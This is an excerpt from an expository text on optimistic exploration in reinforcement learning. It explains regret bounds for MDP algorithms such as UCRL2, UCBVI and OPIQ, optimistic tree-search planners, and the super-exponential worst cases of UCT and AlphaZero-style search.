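An episode ends when the agent has tried some state-action pair as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. In the corridor, this allows at most about 700 changes of plan in a million steps. The limit matters because in the regret proof each change of plan can add as much as the diameter D to the regret. D is the time the fastest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart.

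### Why the regret stays small

With high probability, the true MDP is among the plausible models. By the general argument for optimism, regret is then at most the gap between the reward the optimistic model predicts and the reward the agent receives, plus a small planning error. The remaining step is to show that this gap shrinks as the agent visits the state-action pairs on its path.

Part of the gap comes from overestimated rewards, which the agent corrects as it would in a bandit. The larger part comes from overestimated chances of reaching good states. On one visit, this second error adds at most the total error in the transition probabilities times half the difference in value between the best and worst states.

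That difference is where the diameter enters. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than D units more than another. From the worse state the agent could walk to the better one in D steps on average, missing at most one unit of reward per step. The same limit holds in the optimistic model, whose planner could always choose the true transition probabilities. The optimistic and the true probabilities each lie within the confidence width of the observed frequencies, so they differ by at most twice that width. The loss from a visit to a pair with n earlier trials is then at most about

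D × √(14 S ln(2AT/δ) / n)

where T is now the total number of steps. Over m visits to one pair, the terms 1/√n add up to at most about 2√m. There are SA pairs, and the sum is largest when the T steps are spread evenly over them, which gives SA × 2√(T/SA) = 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives DS√(AT). With all the constants, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ 34 × DS√(AT ln(T/δ))

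for every T above 1. If some state cannot be reached, D is infinite and the bound is empty.

They also prove that, with at least 10 states and 10 actions and large enough D and T, every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) on some MDP. Their example uses pairs of states, with reward 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Every action in a zero-reward state leads to the other state in its pair with probability 4/D, except for one action in one pair, which has a slightly higher probability. When D is larger, all these actions succeed less often, so it takes more trials to find the better one.

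The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), or about 19 in the corridor, where D is 19. Like the R-MAX threshold, the UCRL2 bound describes growth. With δ = 0.05, it guarantees an average regret below 0.01 per step in the corridor only after about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

### What resets change

Many tasks start afresh at regular intervals, as a video game does. Azar and colleagues study MDPs that reset after every H steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), needs no set of plausible models. Before each episode it computes values backwards, starting from the last step:

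optimistic value of an action at step h = reward + average optimistic value of the next state at step h + 1 + bonus

The average over next states uses the observed transition frequencies. No value may exceed H, and an action the agent has never tried in a state gets the value H. In the simpler of two versions, the bonus for a state-action pair tried n times is 7H ln(5SAT/δ)/√n. Because the backward calculation includes the bonus, uncertainty about the last cell of a corridor raises the values of all the cells before it.

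The proof of optimism works backward from the last step, as the calculation does. After the last step, the true and estimated values are both 0. Suppose all estimates for step h + 1 are at least the true optimal values. Before the bonus is added, an estimate for step h can then be too low only if good next states have, by chance, appeared less often in the data than their true probabilities predict. The bonus is large enough to cover that shortfall, so the estimates for step h are also at least the optimal values. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that the estimated value at the start of the episode is at least the optimal value. The episode's regret is therefore at most the difference between that estimate and what the policy earns on average. This difference consists of the bonuses and estimation errors along the policy's path.

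UCBVI has a smaller regret bound than earlier methods because its bonus only has to cover the error in one number, the average value of the next state. UCRL2 allows for errors in all S transition probabilities at once, which makes its bound larger by a factor of √S. With the simple bonus, UCBVI's regret is of order H√(SAT), ignoring logarithms. The other version replaces the limit H in the bonus with the observed variation in the next state's value, which lowers the regret to order √(HSAT) and matches the lower bound for episodes of fixed length. This better rate applies once T exceeds H³S³A, which is 128 million steps for the corridor with resets every 20 steps.

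The diameter no longer appears in the bound because a bad state can hurt the agent only until the episode ends. The proof therefore works even if some states can't be reached from others. But regret compares the agent only with policies that also have H steps per episode. If the corridor resets after ten steps, no policy reaches the far end, and an agent that always goes back has no regret.

### Which bounds are best?

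For problems without resets, the diameter D usually overstates the difficulty. The proof depends on how much more one state can be worth than another, and the diameter is only an upper limit on that difference. Theorists call the actual difference under an optimal policy the span of the bias, written here as W. In the corridor, each step toward the reward is worth 0.05, so W is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, while D is 19.

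The bound for *REGAL* uses the smaller quantity, W, but the algorithm needs an upper limit on W in advance, and nobody has an efficient way to run it. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removes both obstacles with an algorithm called PMEVI-DT. It starts from a set of plausible models such as UCRL2's, estimates from the data how much the values of different states can differ, and keeps the optimistic planner within those limits. Its regret is of order √(WSAT), up to logarithms.

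| Algorithm | Order of regret | Corridor, as a multiple of √T | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | 537 | finite diameter |
| *REGAL* | WS√(AT) | 27 | known limit on W, no efficient computation |
| PMEVI-DT | √(WSAT) | 6 | W finite but unknown |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | H√(SAT) | 126 | reset every 20 steps |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | √(HSAT) | 28 | reset every 20 steps |

The corridor column leaves out constants and logarithms. PMEVI-DT and the better version of UCBVI match the lower bounds for their settings, so later work can improve only the logarithms, the constants and the terms that matter in shorter runs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents UCBVI with the variance bonus as matching the lower bound when the transition probabilities can change from step to step.

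Boone and Zhang's full bound has a second term of order W S^(5/2) A^(3/2) T^(9/20), which grows only slightly more slowly than √T. If we take the hidden constants to be 1 and ignore the logarithms, this term is larger than the √T term in the corridor until about 10⁵⁸ steps.

Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) had earlier claimed the best rate, regret of order √(DSAT), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, for a practical algorithm based on tighter confidence bounds. Their claim is less secure. Boone and Zhang leave it out of their comparison and write that the algorithms which refined the confidence set in this way had fallen short of that rate.

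### How much does optimism cost when one action is clearly better?

These are all worst-case bounds. If there is a gap between the best and the second-best choice, regret can grow logarithmically with time, as it does for UCB1. Jaksch and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for UCRL2 of order D²S²A ln T/g plus a constant, where g is the gap in average reward between the best and the second-best policy.

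With a very large number of states, S has to disappear from the bound. A common assumption is that a list of d known numbers describes each pair of state and action, and that the transition probabilities are linear in these numbers. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study this case for episodes of H steps. Here Δ is the smallest loss from any action that is not optimal. For LSVI-UCB++, an optimistic algorithm that is already close to the best possible in the worst case, they prove regret of order

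d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵

up to logarithms. The best earlier result for such MDPs was d³H⁵/Δ, for a different algorithm. The improvement shows only when the gap is small, because the second term does not depend on Δ. With ten features, Δ has to be below about 1/10,000 before the new bound beats all the earlier ones that Zhang and colleagues list.

They also prove that d²H³/Δ is unavoidable for a broad class of optimistic algorithms whose bonus comes from an ellipsoid of plausible weights and stays active throughout learning. Their lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is dH³ ln K/Δ after K episodes, so optimism may increase regret by a factor of d here. The fertiliser example proves that optimism is similarly wasteful in linear bandits, but in this setting nobody has shown an algorithm that avoids the extra factor, and the general lower bound may be too low.

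### Bonuses for information

An agent could also explore by seeking information for its own sake. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that neuroscientists use, scores an action by its expected reward plus the information it is expected to yield. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare this rule with Bayes-UCBVI, a version of UCBVI that takes its optimistic values from a probability distribution over models. Their two agents differ only in the exploration term.

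After n trials, the information from another trial shrinks like 1/n, while the error in the estimated value shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. Up to constant factors, the bonus is 0.01 and the error is 0.1 after 100 trials, and they are 0.0001 and 0.01 after 10,000 trials. The bonus soon becomes too small to correct an unlucky estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, if the weight on information stays fixed, in some MDPs the agent has a constant chance of permanently giving up the optimal action, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

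Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it properly brings the regret back to order √T. But the new bound is up to √S times larger than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, so for a fixed reward function the agent gains nothing by seeking information. This is not evidence against information-directed sampling in bandits, which weighs information against regret instead of adding it to the reward.

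The result changes if an adversary sets a new reward function for each episode after looking at the agent's data. The bonuses in Bayes-UCBVI are reliable for any reward function fixed in advance, but an adversary can search for one where the data happen to give poor estimates. The regret of Bayes-UCBVI can then reach order K/ln K over K episodes, almost as bad as never learning. With the corrected information bonus, which doesn't depend on the rewards, regret stays of order √T. UCRL2's confidence sets give the same protection because they limit the error in the transition probabilities themselves, so the extra factor of √S is useful here, although it is unnecessary when the rewards are fixed.

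### Neural networks

All these methods assume that the agent can assign a high value to an untried action and keep that value high until the agent tries it. This is easy in a table, where each state-action pair has its own entry, but harder in a neural network, because training on one input also changes the outputs for others.

*Optimistic Exploration Even With A Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) showed how this undermines optimism. With the usual initialisation, a network's value estimates start near 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. Suppose there is one state with two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1. If the agent tries the poorer action first, its estimate for that action rises above 0 and it repeats the action forever. Adding a bonus to the reward makes this worse, because only the action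 the agent has tried receives it.

A programmer can make the network start with high outputs, but the outputs don't reliably stay high during training. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to start at an output of 3 and trained them on the same few points of a simple curve. Away from those points, the trained networks gave very different outputs, some far below 3.

Their remedy takes the optimism out of the network. Their algorithm, OPIQ, adds a term to the network's estimate Q for a pair with n earlier trials:

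optimistic value = Q + C/(n + 1)^M

With C = 10 and M = 2, the extra term is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one trial and 0.1 after nine. The agent uses the sum to choose actions, which leads it to try new ones. It also uses the sum for the next state when it updates the network, so earlier states get optimistic values too, as in the corridor. For problems small enough to store the values in a table, Rashid and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(H⁴SAT), up to logarithmic factors, when M is at least 1.

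With images as input, the agent almost never sees the same state twice, so OPIQ has to count similar states together. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, it counted reduced versions of the screen. OPIQ did better on tasks with rare rewards than versions of DQN that only added a count-based bonus to the reward. Its optimism still depended on its counts, so if two different situations share a count, trying an action in one removes the incentive to try it in the other.

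More recent work replaces counts with disagreement among several networks. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains groups of networks to predict the next state, the reward and the longer-term value. The agent receives judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better, instead of a numerical reward. It simulates many sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted reward plus the uncertainty in all three predictions. It then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. Once it has used up its allowance of judgements, it stops exploring in this way and follows a learned policy.

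On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 needed fewer interactions on average than model-free methods or model-based planning without optimism. It also succeeded earlier on most of the tasks. The preference comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well UBP2 copes with inconsistent human judgements.

Nabail and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but the proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. The robot experiments used groups of neural networks instead. Disagreement among these networks about the next state and the longer-term value reflects ordinary randomness as well as lack of knowledge. The planner may therefore keep returning to an action whose outcome is merely unpredictable, because further trials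 would not remove the bonus for uncertainty.

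## How does an optimistic planner search a tree of possible futures?

A planner with an exact simulator can find out what any action does without taking it, but its time is limited. With five actions available at each step, there are almost 10 million ten-step plans, and the agent may have to act after a few thousand simulated steps. In *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems*, Hren and Munos (2008) asked which plans to examine first so that the recommended action is as good as possible whenever time runs out.

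The planner builds a tree in which each node stands for a sequence of actions from the current state. A node's depth d is the number of actions in its sequence. To expand a node, the planner simulates every possible action from the state where the sequence ends and adds one node per action. One simulation of each action is enough because the system is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always gives the same reward and next state.

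If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, each node that the planner has not yet expanded gets the score

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1) r_(d−1) + γ^d/(1 − γ)

The terms with r are the discounted rewards along the sequence. The last term is what the agent would collect if every later step gave a reward of 1. The planner always expands the node with the highest score. When time runs out, it leaves out the last term and recommends the first action of the sequence with the highest total discounted reward. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Leurent and Maillard, 2020) therefore describes the search as optimistic and the recommendation as conservative.

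Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and γ = 0.5. Going left pays 1 and then nothing, whatever the agent does next. Going right pays 0.2. The right node's score is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the planner starts on the left:

| Depth reached on the left | Score of each node there | Expansions so far | Score of the right node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
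| 3 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 | 8 | 1.2 |

After eight expansions, every score on the left is below 1.2, so the planner expands the right node. If going right yields no further reward, the two new nodes score 0.7. The left branch already has a reward of 1, so the planner never returns to the right and has wasted one expansion.

But suppose one continuation on the right pays 1 at every step, while leaving it pays nothing from then on. Going right is then worth 1.2, and going left is worth only 1. The score along the good continuation stays at 1.2, so the planner follows it. After the eleventh expansion, the rewards along that path total 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.075, and the planner recommends going right instead of left.

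### Why the upper bounds are sound

A node's score is an upper bound on the value of every plan that starts with its sequence of actions. The rewards up to depth d are known exactly because the simulator is exact. Each later reward is at most 1, so together they can add at most γ^d + γ^(d+1) + …, which equals γ^d/(1 − γ). Unlike the confidence bounds in the earlier sections, this bound holds with certainty.

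Expanding a node never raises the bound. Each new score replaces an assumed reward of 1 with the simulated reward r, so it equals the old score minus γ^d(1 − r). On the left branch above, the score falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25 and 1.125.

The guarantee depends on the limit of 1 being correct. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0.7 at every later step, for a total of 1.7. Some node on the left then always scores at least 1.7, so the planner never opens the right node, which scores 1.2. This is the right decision as long as no reward exceeds 1. But if the right branch gives 2 at every later step, it is worth 2.2, and the planner will never find this out, however long it runs, because it underestimates that branch and so never tests it. UCT, the best-known method of Monte Carlo tree search, uses bandit bonuses that can be too low in the same way.

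### From depth to regret

Let v* be the value of the best plan. That plan always passes through some unexpanded node, whose score is at least v*. When the planner expands a node at depth d, this node has the highest score of all, so its score is also at least v*. Subtracting the hoped-for part gives

reward collected on the way to the expanded node ≥ v* − γ^d/(1 − γ)

The recommended action starts a sequence that has collected at least as much reward, and later rewards can't be negative. The simple regret is therefore at most γ^d/(1 − γ), where d is the depth of the deepest expanded node. In the example, that depth is 3 after eight expansions, so the bound is 0.25. If the good continuation on the right exists, the actual regret from recommending left at that point is 0.2.

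The inequality also limits where the planner can spend its time. It expands a node at depth d only if some plan through that node comes within γ^d/(1 − γ) of the best. Call such nodes near-optimal, and let N(d) be their number at depth d. The near-optimal branching factor κ is the rate at which they multiply per level in the long run:

κ = the upper limit of N(d)^(1/d) as d grows

It lies between 1 and the number of actions K. If N(d) grows like κ^d and κ is above 1, the planner can reach depth d with about κ^d expansions, even if it has to expand every near-optimal node on the way. To bring γ^d down to ε it needs a depth of log(1/ε)/log(1/γ), so the cost is of order

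(1/ε)^(log κ / log(1/γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the depth is about 22. The planner needs about 50 expansions if κ is 1.2, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ if κ is 5. These counts leave out constants, including the regret bound's factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Including that factor doubles the depth to about 44 and squares the counts, to about 2,900 and 4 × 10³⁰. If κ is 1 and the number of near-optimal nodes per level stays bounded, each expansion adds a fixed amount of depth on average, and the regret bound shrinks exponentially with the number of expansions.

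### What makes κ large or small?

κ is large when good plans are hard to tell apart. *Optimistic planning in Markov decision processes using a generative model* (Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos, 2014) explains that if all policies are very good, the planner has to explore many nodes to separate the best from the rest. In that case κ is close to K, and optimism has no advantage over trying every sequence. If the first few rewards rule out bad plans, κ can be close to 1.

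In the small example, when the right branch gives no reward after the 0.2, every plan that starts with left is worth exactly 1, so the near-optimal nodes double at each level and κ is 2. When the right branch has its one good continuation, each level beyond depth 3 has a single near-optimal node, so κ is 1. A large κ doesn't always mean a bad recommendation. In the first case, the planner recommends the correct action from the first expansion onwards, although its guarantee improves slowly.

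Long stretches without reward often make the search broad, because all nodes at the same depth then have the same score and the planner works through the tree level by level. Leurent and Maillard ran the Hren–Munos planner on a grid with four directions of movement and rewards only near a distant goal. Their budget of 5,460 simulator calls was enough for a full tree six moves deep, but the rewards began at least ten moves away, so the planner kept simulating states close to the start.

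Much of that work was repetition, because different sequences of moves lead to the same cell. There are more than a million sequences of ten moves but at most 221 cells within ten moves of the start. Leurent and Maillard changed the planner to store each state once, so that new information about a state tightens the bounds on every path leading there. This version spread its search evenly over the grid, found the goal and then kept sampling it. Leurent and Maillard also proved that merging states never increases the branching factor in the regret bound, and gave an example where the factor falls from K − 1 to 1.

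They also tested a version for random transitions, a case no theorem covers, on a sailing task with changing wind. Judging by how fast regret fell, its effective branching factor was about 1.2, compared with about 3.6 for four tree planners. At those rates, halving the regret multiplies the number of simulator calls needed by ten with merging and by more than 30 million without it.

Duplicates also arise in searches for a formula that fits a set of data, since one function can be written in many ways. *EGG-SR* (2025) builds these equivalences into several search methods, including a tree search, which it analyses using κ. Its proof assumes that the tree search follows the Hren–Munos rule instead of UCT.

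### Optimistic search for a cautious plan

A planner can be optimistic about unexamined futures while being pessimistic about which model is correct. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, consider a planner that has several candidate models and looks for the plan with the best worst-case value across them. It simulates each action sequence in all the models, takes the lowest total as the reward collected so far, and adds γ^d/(1 − γ) as before. This score is an upper bound on the worst-case value, so the same proof gives a regret bound of the same form.

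The planner has to take the worst case across the models for each whole sequence of actions. Suppose turning left gives a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and turning right does the opposite. Each model has a plan worth 1, but no single plan guarantees more than 0. A planner that found the best plan for each model separately, and then took the lower of the two values, would wrongly calculate a guaranteed value of 1.

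Leurent and colleagues tested the method on a simulated roundabout where the other drivers' exits were unknown. Over 100 episodes, a planner that picked one model at random averaged a return of 8.85, with a worst return of 2.09. The cautious planner averaged 10.78, with a worst return of 8.99. This was close to the results of a planner that knew the true model, which averaged 10.84 with a worst return of 9.83.

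### Random rewards

When rewards are noisy, the reward collected so far is only an estimate, so the planner has to simulate the same actions repeatedly. OLOP, from Bubeck and Munos's *Open-Loop Optimistic Planning* (2010), replaces each reward in the score with an upper confidence bound on its average. It divides its budget into simulations of equal length and runs the highest-scoring sequence each time. With a budget of 1,000 calls and γ = 0.8, it simulates 90 sequences of 11 actions. Plans that begin with the same actions share the data for those steps.

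An open-loop plan is a fixed list of actions that doesn't change with the states the agent reaches. This loses nothing if transitions are deterministic, but it can reduce the reward if they are random. If the agent will see after its first step which of two doors hides a reward, a policy can always pick the correct door, while a fixed list picks it half the time. OLOP's guarantee compares it only with the best fixed list.

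The planner needs on the order of (1/ε)² or (1/ε)^(log κ / log(1/γ)) samples, whichever is larger. The first term is the usual number needed to average out noise. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, noise raises the figure from about 50 to 100 if κ is 1.2 and doesn't change the order if κ is 5.

This guarantee has little bearing on short runs. Leurent and Maillard (2019), in *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning*, found that OLOP often behaves like a planner with no preference among plans. With 90 sequences, its confidence bonus for a step tried T times is about 3/√T. Even if a step has never produced a reward, its upper bound stays above 1 until the planner has tried it nine times. If the step's average reward is 0.5, this takes 36 trials, more than a third of the 90 sequences.

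A bound above 1 is correct but uninformative, since no reward exceeds 1. It also makes longer sequences score higher than shorter ones. OLOP corrects this by giving each plan the lowest score among its opening segments, which at this stage is the score of the first action alone. All plans with the same first action then tie, and OLOP chooses among them arbitrarily.

Leurent and Maillard's revision, KL-OLOP, uses the divergence from KL-UCB, which keeps every upper bound at or below 1, and a less demanding confidence level. They proved that it has the same long-run rate as OLOP. In their tests on simulated highway driving and a grid with lava, OLOP needed around 3,000 calls, and KL-OLOP performed as well with about a tenth of that. The gain was similar on a grid where the reward signal was wrong 15% of the time. The Hren–Munos planner was the fastest on the two tasks without noise but chose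 worse plans on the noisy grid, because it takes a single lucky reward as the true value. For practical use, Leurent and Maillard recommend an even tighter version of KL-OLOP, though they have no regret guarantee for it.

### Random transitions

If an action can lead to several states, a full plan has to specify what to do in each of them. Buşoniu, Munos and colleagues (2011), in *Optimistic planning for sparsely stochastic systems*, assume that the planner knows the probabilities and that each action has only a few possible outcomes. The planner adds every possible next state to the tree and finds the policy with the highest upper bound. The uncertainty in that bound is the sum, over the policy's unexpanded states, of

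probability of reaching the state × γ^d/(1 − γ)

Buşoniu and colleagues' planner expands the state with the largest term, since that state leaves the most reward undecided. It therefore expands a state that the agent reaches 90% of the time before an equally deep one that the agent reaches 10% of the time.

Often the planner doesn't know the probabilities of outcomes and can only sample them from a simulator. Szörényi and colleagues designed the algorithm StOP for this case. For each possible first action, StOP uses simulated runs to estimate upper and lower bounds on the value of the policies that begin with that action. It compares the most promising policy with the best one that starts with a different action, and extends whichever it has planned less far ahead, or the most promising one if they are equal. It stops when no other first action could be better by more than ε.

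The table compares the order of computation required for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with a = log κ / log(1/γ), and omits constants. The definition of κ differs somewhat between rows. With random transitions, κ can be as high as K times the number of possible next states.

| What the planner faces | Order of cost | κ = 1.2 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic system | (1/ε)^a | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Random rewards, fixed lists of actions | (1/ε)^max(2, a) | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
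| Random transitions, known probabilities | (1/ε)^a | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Random transitions, simulator only | (1/ε)^(2 + a) | 5,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Planning with known probabilities can take more computation than sampling. Suppose the agent makes a single choice and then watches a process in which each step leads to one of two equally likely states. Because there are no more decisions to make, StOP only has to average random runs, which takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, or 100 here. A planner that knows the probabilities and adds every possible state to its tree needs about 2²², or 4 million, expansions. Its answer is certain to be correct, while StOP's is only very likely to be.

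StOP is mainly of theoretical interest because it has to store and compare a huge number of policies. *Aggregating Optimistic Planning Trees for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (Kedenburg, Fonteneau and Munos, 2013) presents a simpler method that fixes the random outcomes in advance, builds an optimistic tree for each set of outcomes, and combines the trees to choose an action.

### Unknown reward ranges

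All these planners require the highest possible reward as an input. If the figure is too low, the planner can permanently miss the best branch, as in the example above, and if it is too high, the planner wastes time on worse branches. In the first example, where going right gives a reward of 0.2 and then nothing, the planner opens one node on the right. With the highest reward set to 10, it eventually opens 15 there.

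*Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem with PlaTγPOOS, an algorithm that compares nodes only with others at the same depth. The unknown allowance for future rewards is the same for all of these nodes, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The planner ranks them by the reward collected so far and uses no upper bounds.

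The planner still has to decide how many nodes to open at each depth. In the version without noise, this number shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. With a budget of 1,000 expansions, the planner opens up to 13 nodes at depth 10, two at depth 50 and one at depth 100, and stops at depth 133. The best plan remains in the search as long as the planner can open more nodes at each depth than there are near-optimal nodes. The regret bound is the same as for the Hren–Munos planner up to logarithmic factors, which arise because the planner doesn't know the range. If κ is 1, for example, the Hren–Munos planner could spend almost the whole budget on going deeper.

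With noisy rewards, the number of trials a node needs is also unknown, so PlaTγPOOS runs searches with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more trials per node side by side. Each search uses fewer trials at greater depths, where discounting makes errors matter less. At the end, PlaTγPOOS tests the best plan from each search again and recommends the one that performs best.

Under heavy noise, PlaTγPOOS's regret shrinks at the same rate as OLOP's, but in proportion to the actual noise. OLOP's regret depends on the noise level the user enters, so if that figure is ten times too high, OLOP needs about 100 times as many calls to reach the same regret. The difference is larger when there is little noise and κ is 1, a case that Bartlett and colleagues consider common. OLOP's regret then falls no faster than 1/√n, because its simulated sequences grow only with the logarithm of the budget n. PlaTγPOOS's regret falls at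 least exponentially in √n. Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000 and γ = 0.9, these rates give 0.01 for OLOP and about 0.00003 for PlaTγPOOS.

Bartlett and colleagues tested PlaTγPOOS and OLOP on a task with two actions. Repeating the same action gives rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while switching gives an immediate reward of 2 but restarts the count. PlaTγPOOS collected more reward than OLOP at all four noise levels, even though OLOP had the correct ranges for both reward and noise. OLOP did much worse with wrong ranges. This was a single small task with deterministic transitions, and the theory behind PlaTγPOOS covers random transitions only for fixed lists of actions.

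## Why can Monte Carlo tree search take so long to find the best move?

Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations and judges each move by the average of their results. Its best-known form is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). UCT treats every node of the tree as a separate bandit problem whose options are the available moves. Each simulation has four steps:

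1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest index.
2. On leaving the stored part of the tree, add a new node.
3. Estimate the value of that node, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. Update the number of visits and the average reward of every node on the path.

The index is UCB1's, with visits to the parent in place of the round number:

index = average reward + √(2 ln p / n)

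where p is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. When time runs out, the program recommends the move with the highest average.

UCB1's bonus is valid if an option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the rewards from a move depend on choices the search makes further down, and those choices change as it learns. A node's value is the best result available below it, but its average includes every poor continuation the search has tried. The average plus the bonus can therefore be lower than the true value, whereas the Hren–Munos planner's score is never too low if the reward limit is correct.

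Kocsis and Szepesvári knew that the rewards drift in this way, and stated a theorem that the chance of recommending a wrong move still falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call the proof incomplete because it relies on the logarithmic bonus from ordinary bandits. They proved convergence in deterministic problems for a bonus that grows as a power of the parent's visits. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) studies problems with random transitions. Even if the search converges in the limit, it can take a very long time to find the best move.

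### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, used a chain of D steps to show how long the search can take. At each step the agent can exit or continue. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, the second 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 for the last. Continuing D times gives a reward of 1. With D = 10, the exit rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, so each one the search discovers makes continuing look worse.

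Suppose UCT has run 10,000 simulations on this chain, of which 9,200 took the first exit. The exit's index is 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94. The other 800 simulations have returned no reward above 0.8, so the index for continuing is at most 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. This index is meant to be an upper bound, but it is too low, because the true value of continuing is 1. To reach the end, a simulation has to continue at all ten nodes, and each node gets fewer visits than the one before it.

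*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an error in the original proof. It begins with a polynomial variant of UCT, whose bonus is √(√p / n). When the parent has 10,000 visits, this bonus is more than twice UCT's.

Consider the moment just before the search reaches the end for the first time, and let m(d) be the number of simulations that have passed through the node d steps along the chain. The next simulation will continue at every node. At node d − 1, the exit pays 1 − d/D, while the rewards found further on average at most 1 − (d + 1)/D. The bonus for continuing must therefore exceed the exit's bonus by at least 1/D. This has two consequences:

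- The search has exited at least as often as it has continued, so m(d−1) ≥ 2m(d).
- The bonus for continuing is itself at least 1/D, so √(√m(d−1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D, which rearranges to m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/D²)².

Dividing the second inequality by D⁴ gives

m(d−1)/D⁴ ≥ (m(d)/D⁴)²

Once m(d) is larger than D⁴, the ratio m(d)/D⁴ is at least squared with each step back towards the root. Close to the end of the chain the numbers are too small for this, and only the doubling matters. For D = 25, applying whichever inequality is stronger gives:

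| Steps along the chain | Minimum number of visits |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 |
| 14 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1.05 million |
| 3 | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 20 million |
| 1 | 1.05 billion |
| 0 (the root) | 2.8 trillion |

Breadth-first search, which works through the tree level by level and ignores the rewards on the way, needs about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million.

For the general bound, Orseau and Munos use doubling until m(d) reaches 2D⁴ and squaring after that. The search then needs at least 2^(2^k) simulations, where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down. For a chain of 33 steps, k = 10, so it needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations, a number with 309 digits. Breadth-first search needs about 2³³, or 8.6 billion.

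On short chains the effect may not appear. For D = 20, correcting an error in Coquelin and Munos's calculation lowers the guaranteed minimum from 10^156,837 simulations to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, which is fewer than breadth-first search needs. They had added the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 + …, but repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + ….

### UCT and AlphaZero

With UCT's own bonus, the second inequality becomes

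m(d−1) ≥ e^(m(d)/(2D²))

so each step back towards the root can raise the number of visits exponentially instead of squaring it. UCT's smaller bonus makes the wait longer. Coquelin and Munos call UCT "too optimistic", but they trace the problem to bounds that are not true upper bounds and to too little exploration. As a use of optimism in the face of uncertainty, UCT isn't optimistic enough.

DeepMind's game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a different rule, often called PUCT:

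score = average value + c × P × √p / (n + 1)

Here P is the prior, the probability that a trained neural network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. Orseau and Munos analyse the rule with a uniform prior, so P is 1/2 for both moves. With c = 4 they get m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/(2D))², which again leads to a double exponential.

| Rule | Minimum number of simulations | Example | Breadth-first search |
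|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | a tower of D − 3 − 3 log₂ D exponentials | D = 16: e³², about 8 × 10¹³ | about 65,500 |
| Polynomial UCT | 2^(2^k), k = D − 2 − 4 log₂ D | D = 33: 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ | about 8.6 billion |
| AlphaZero rule, uniform prior, c = 4 | 2^(2^k), k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(2D) | D = 20: 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ | about 1 million |

The height of the tower and k are rounded down. (Orseau and Munos give larger figures in their own examples, such as 2²⁰⁴⁸ for the AlphaZero rule at D = 20, but their formulas yield the ones in the table.)

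These results assume that the search breaks ties in favour of the exit and can take the same exit repeatedly. Since the chain is deterministic, a program could close each exit after one visit and would then reach the end on simulation D + 1. Orseau and Munos note this and suggest replacing the exits with infinite branches, so that there are no terminal states to close. The results also depend on the uniform prior, since a network that strongly favoured continuing would take the search straight down the chain.

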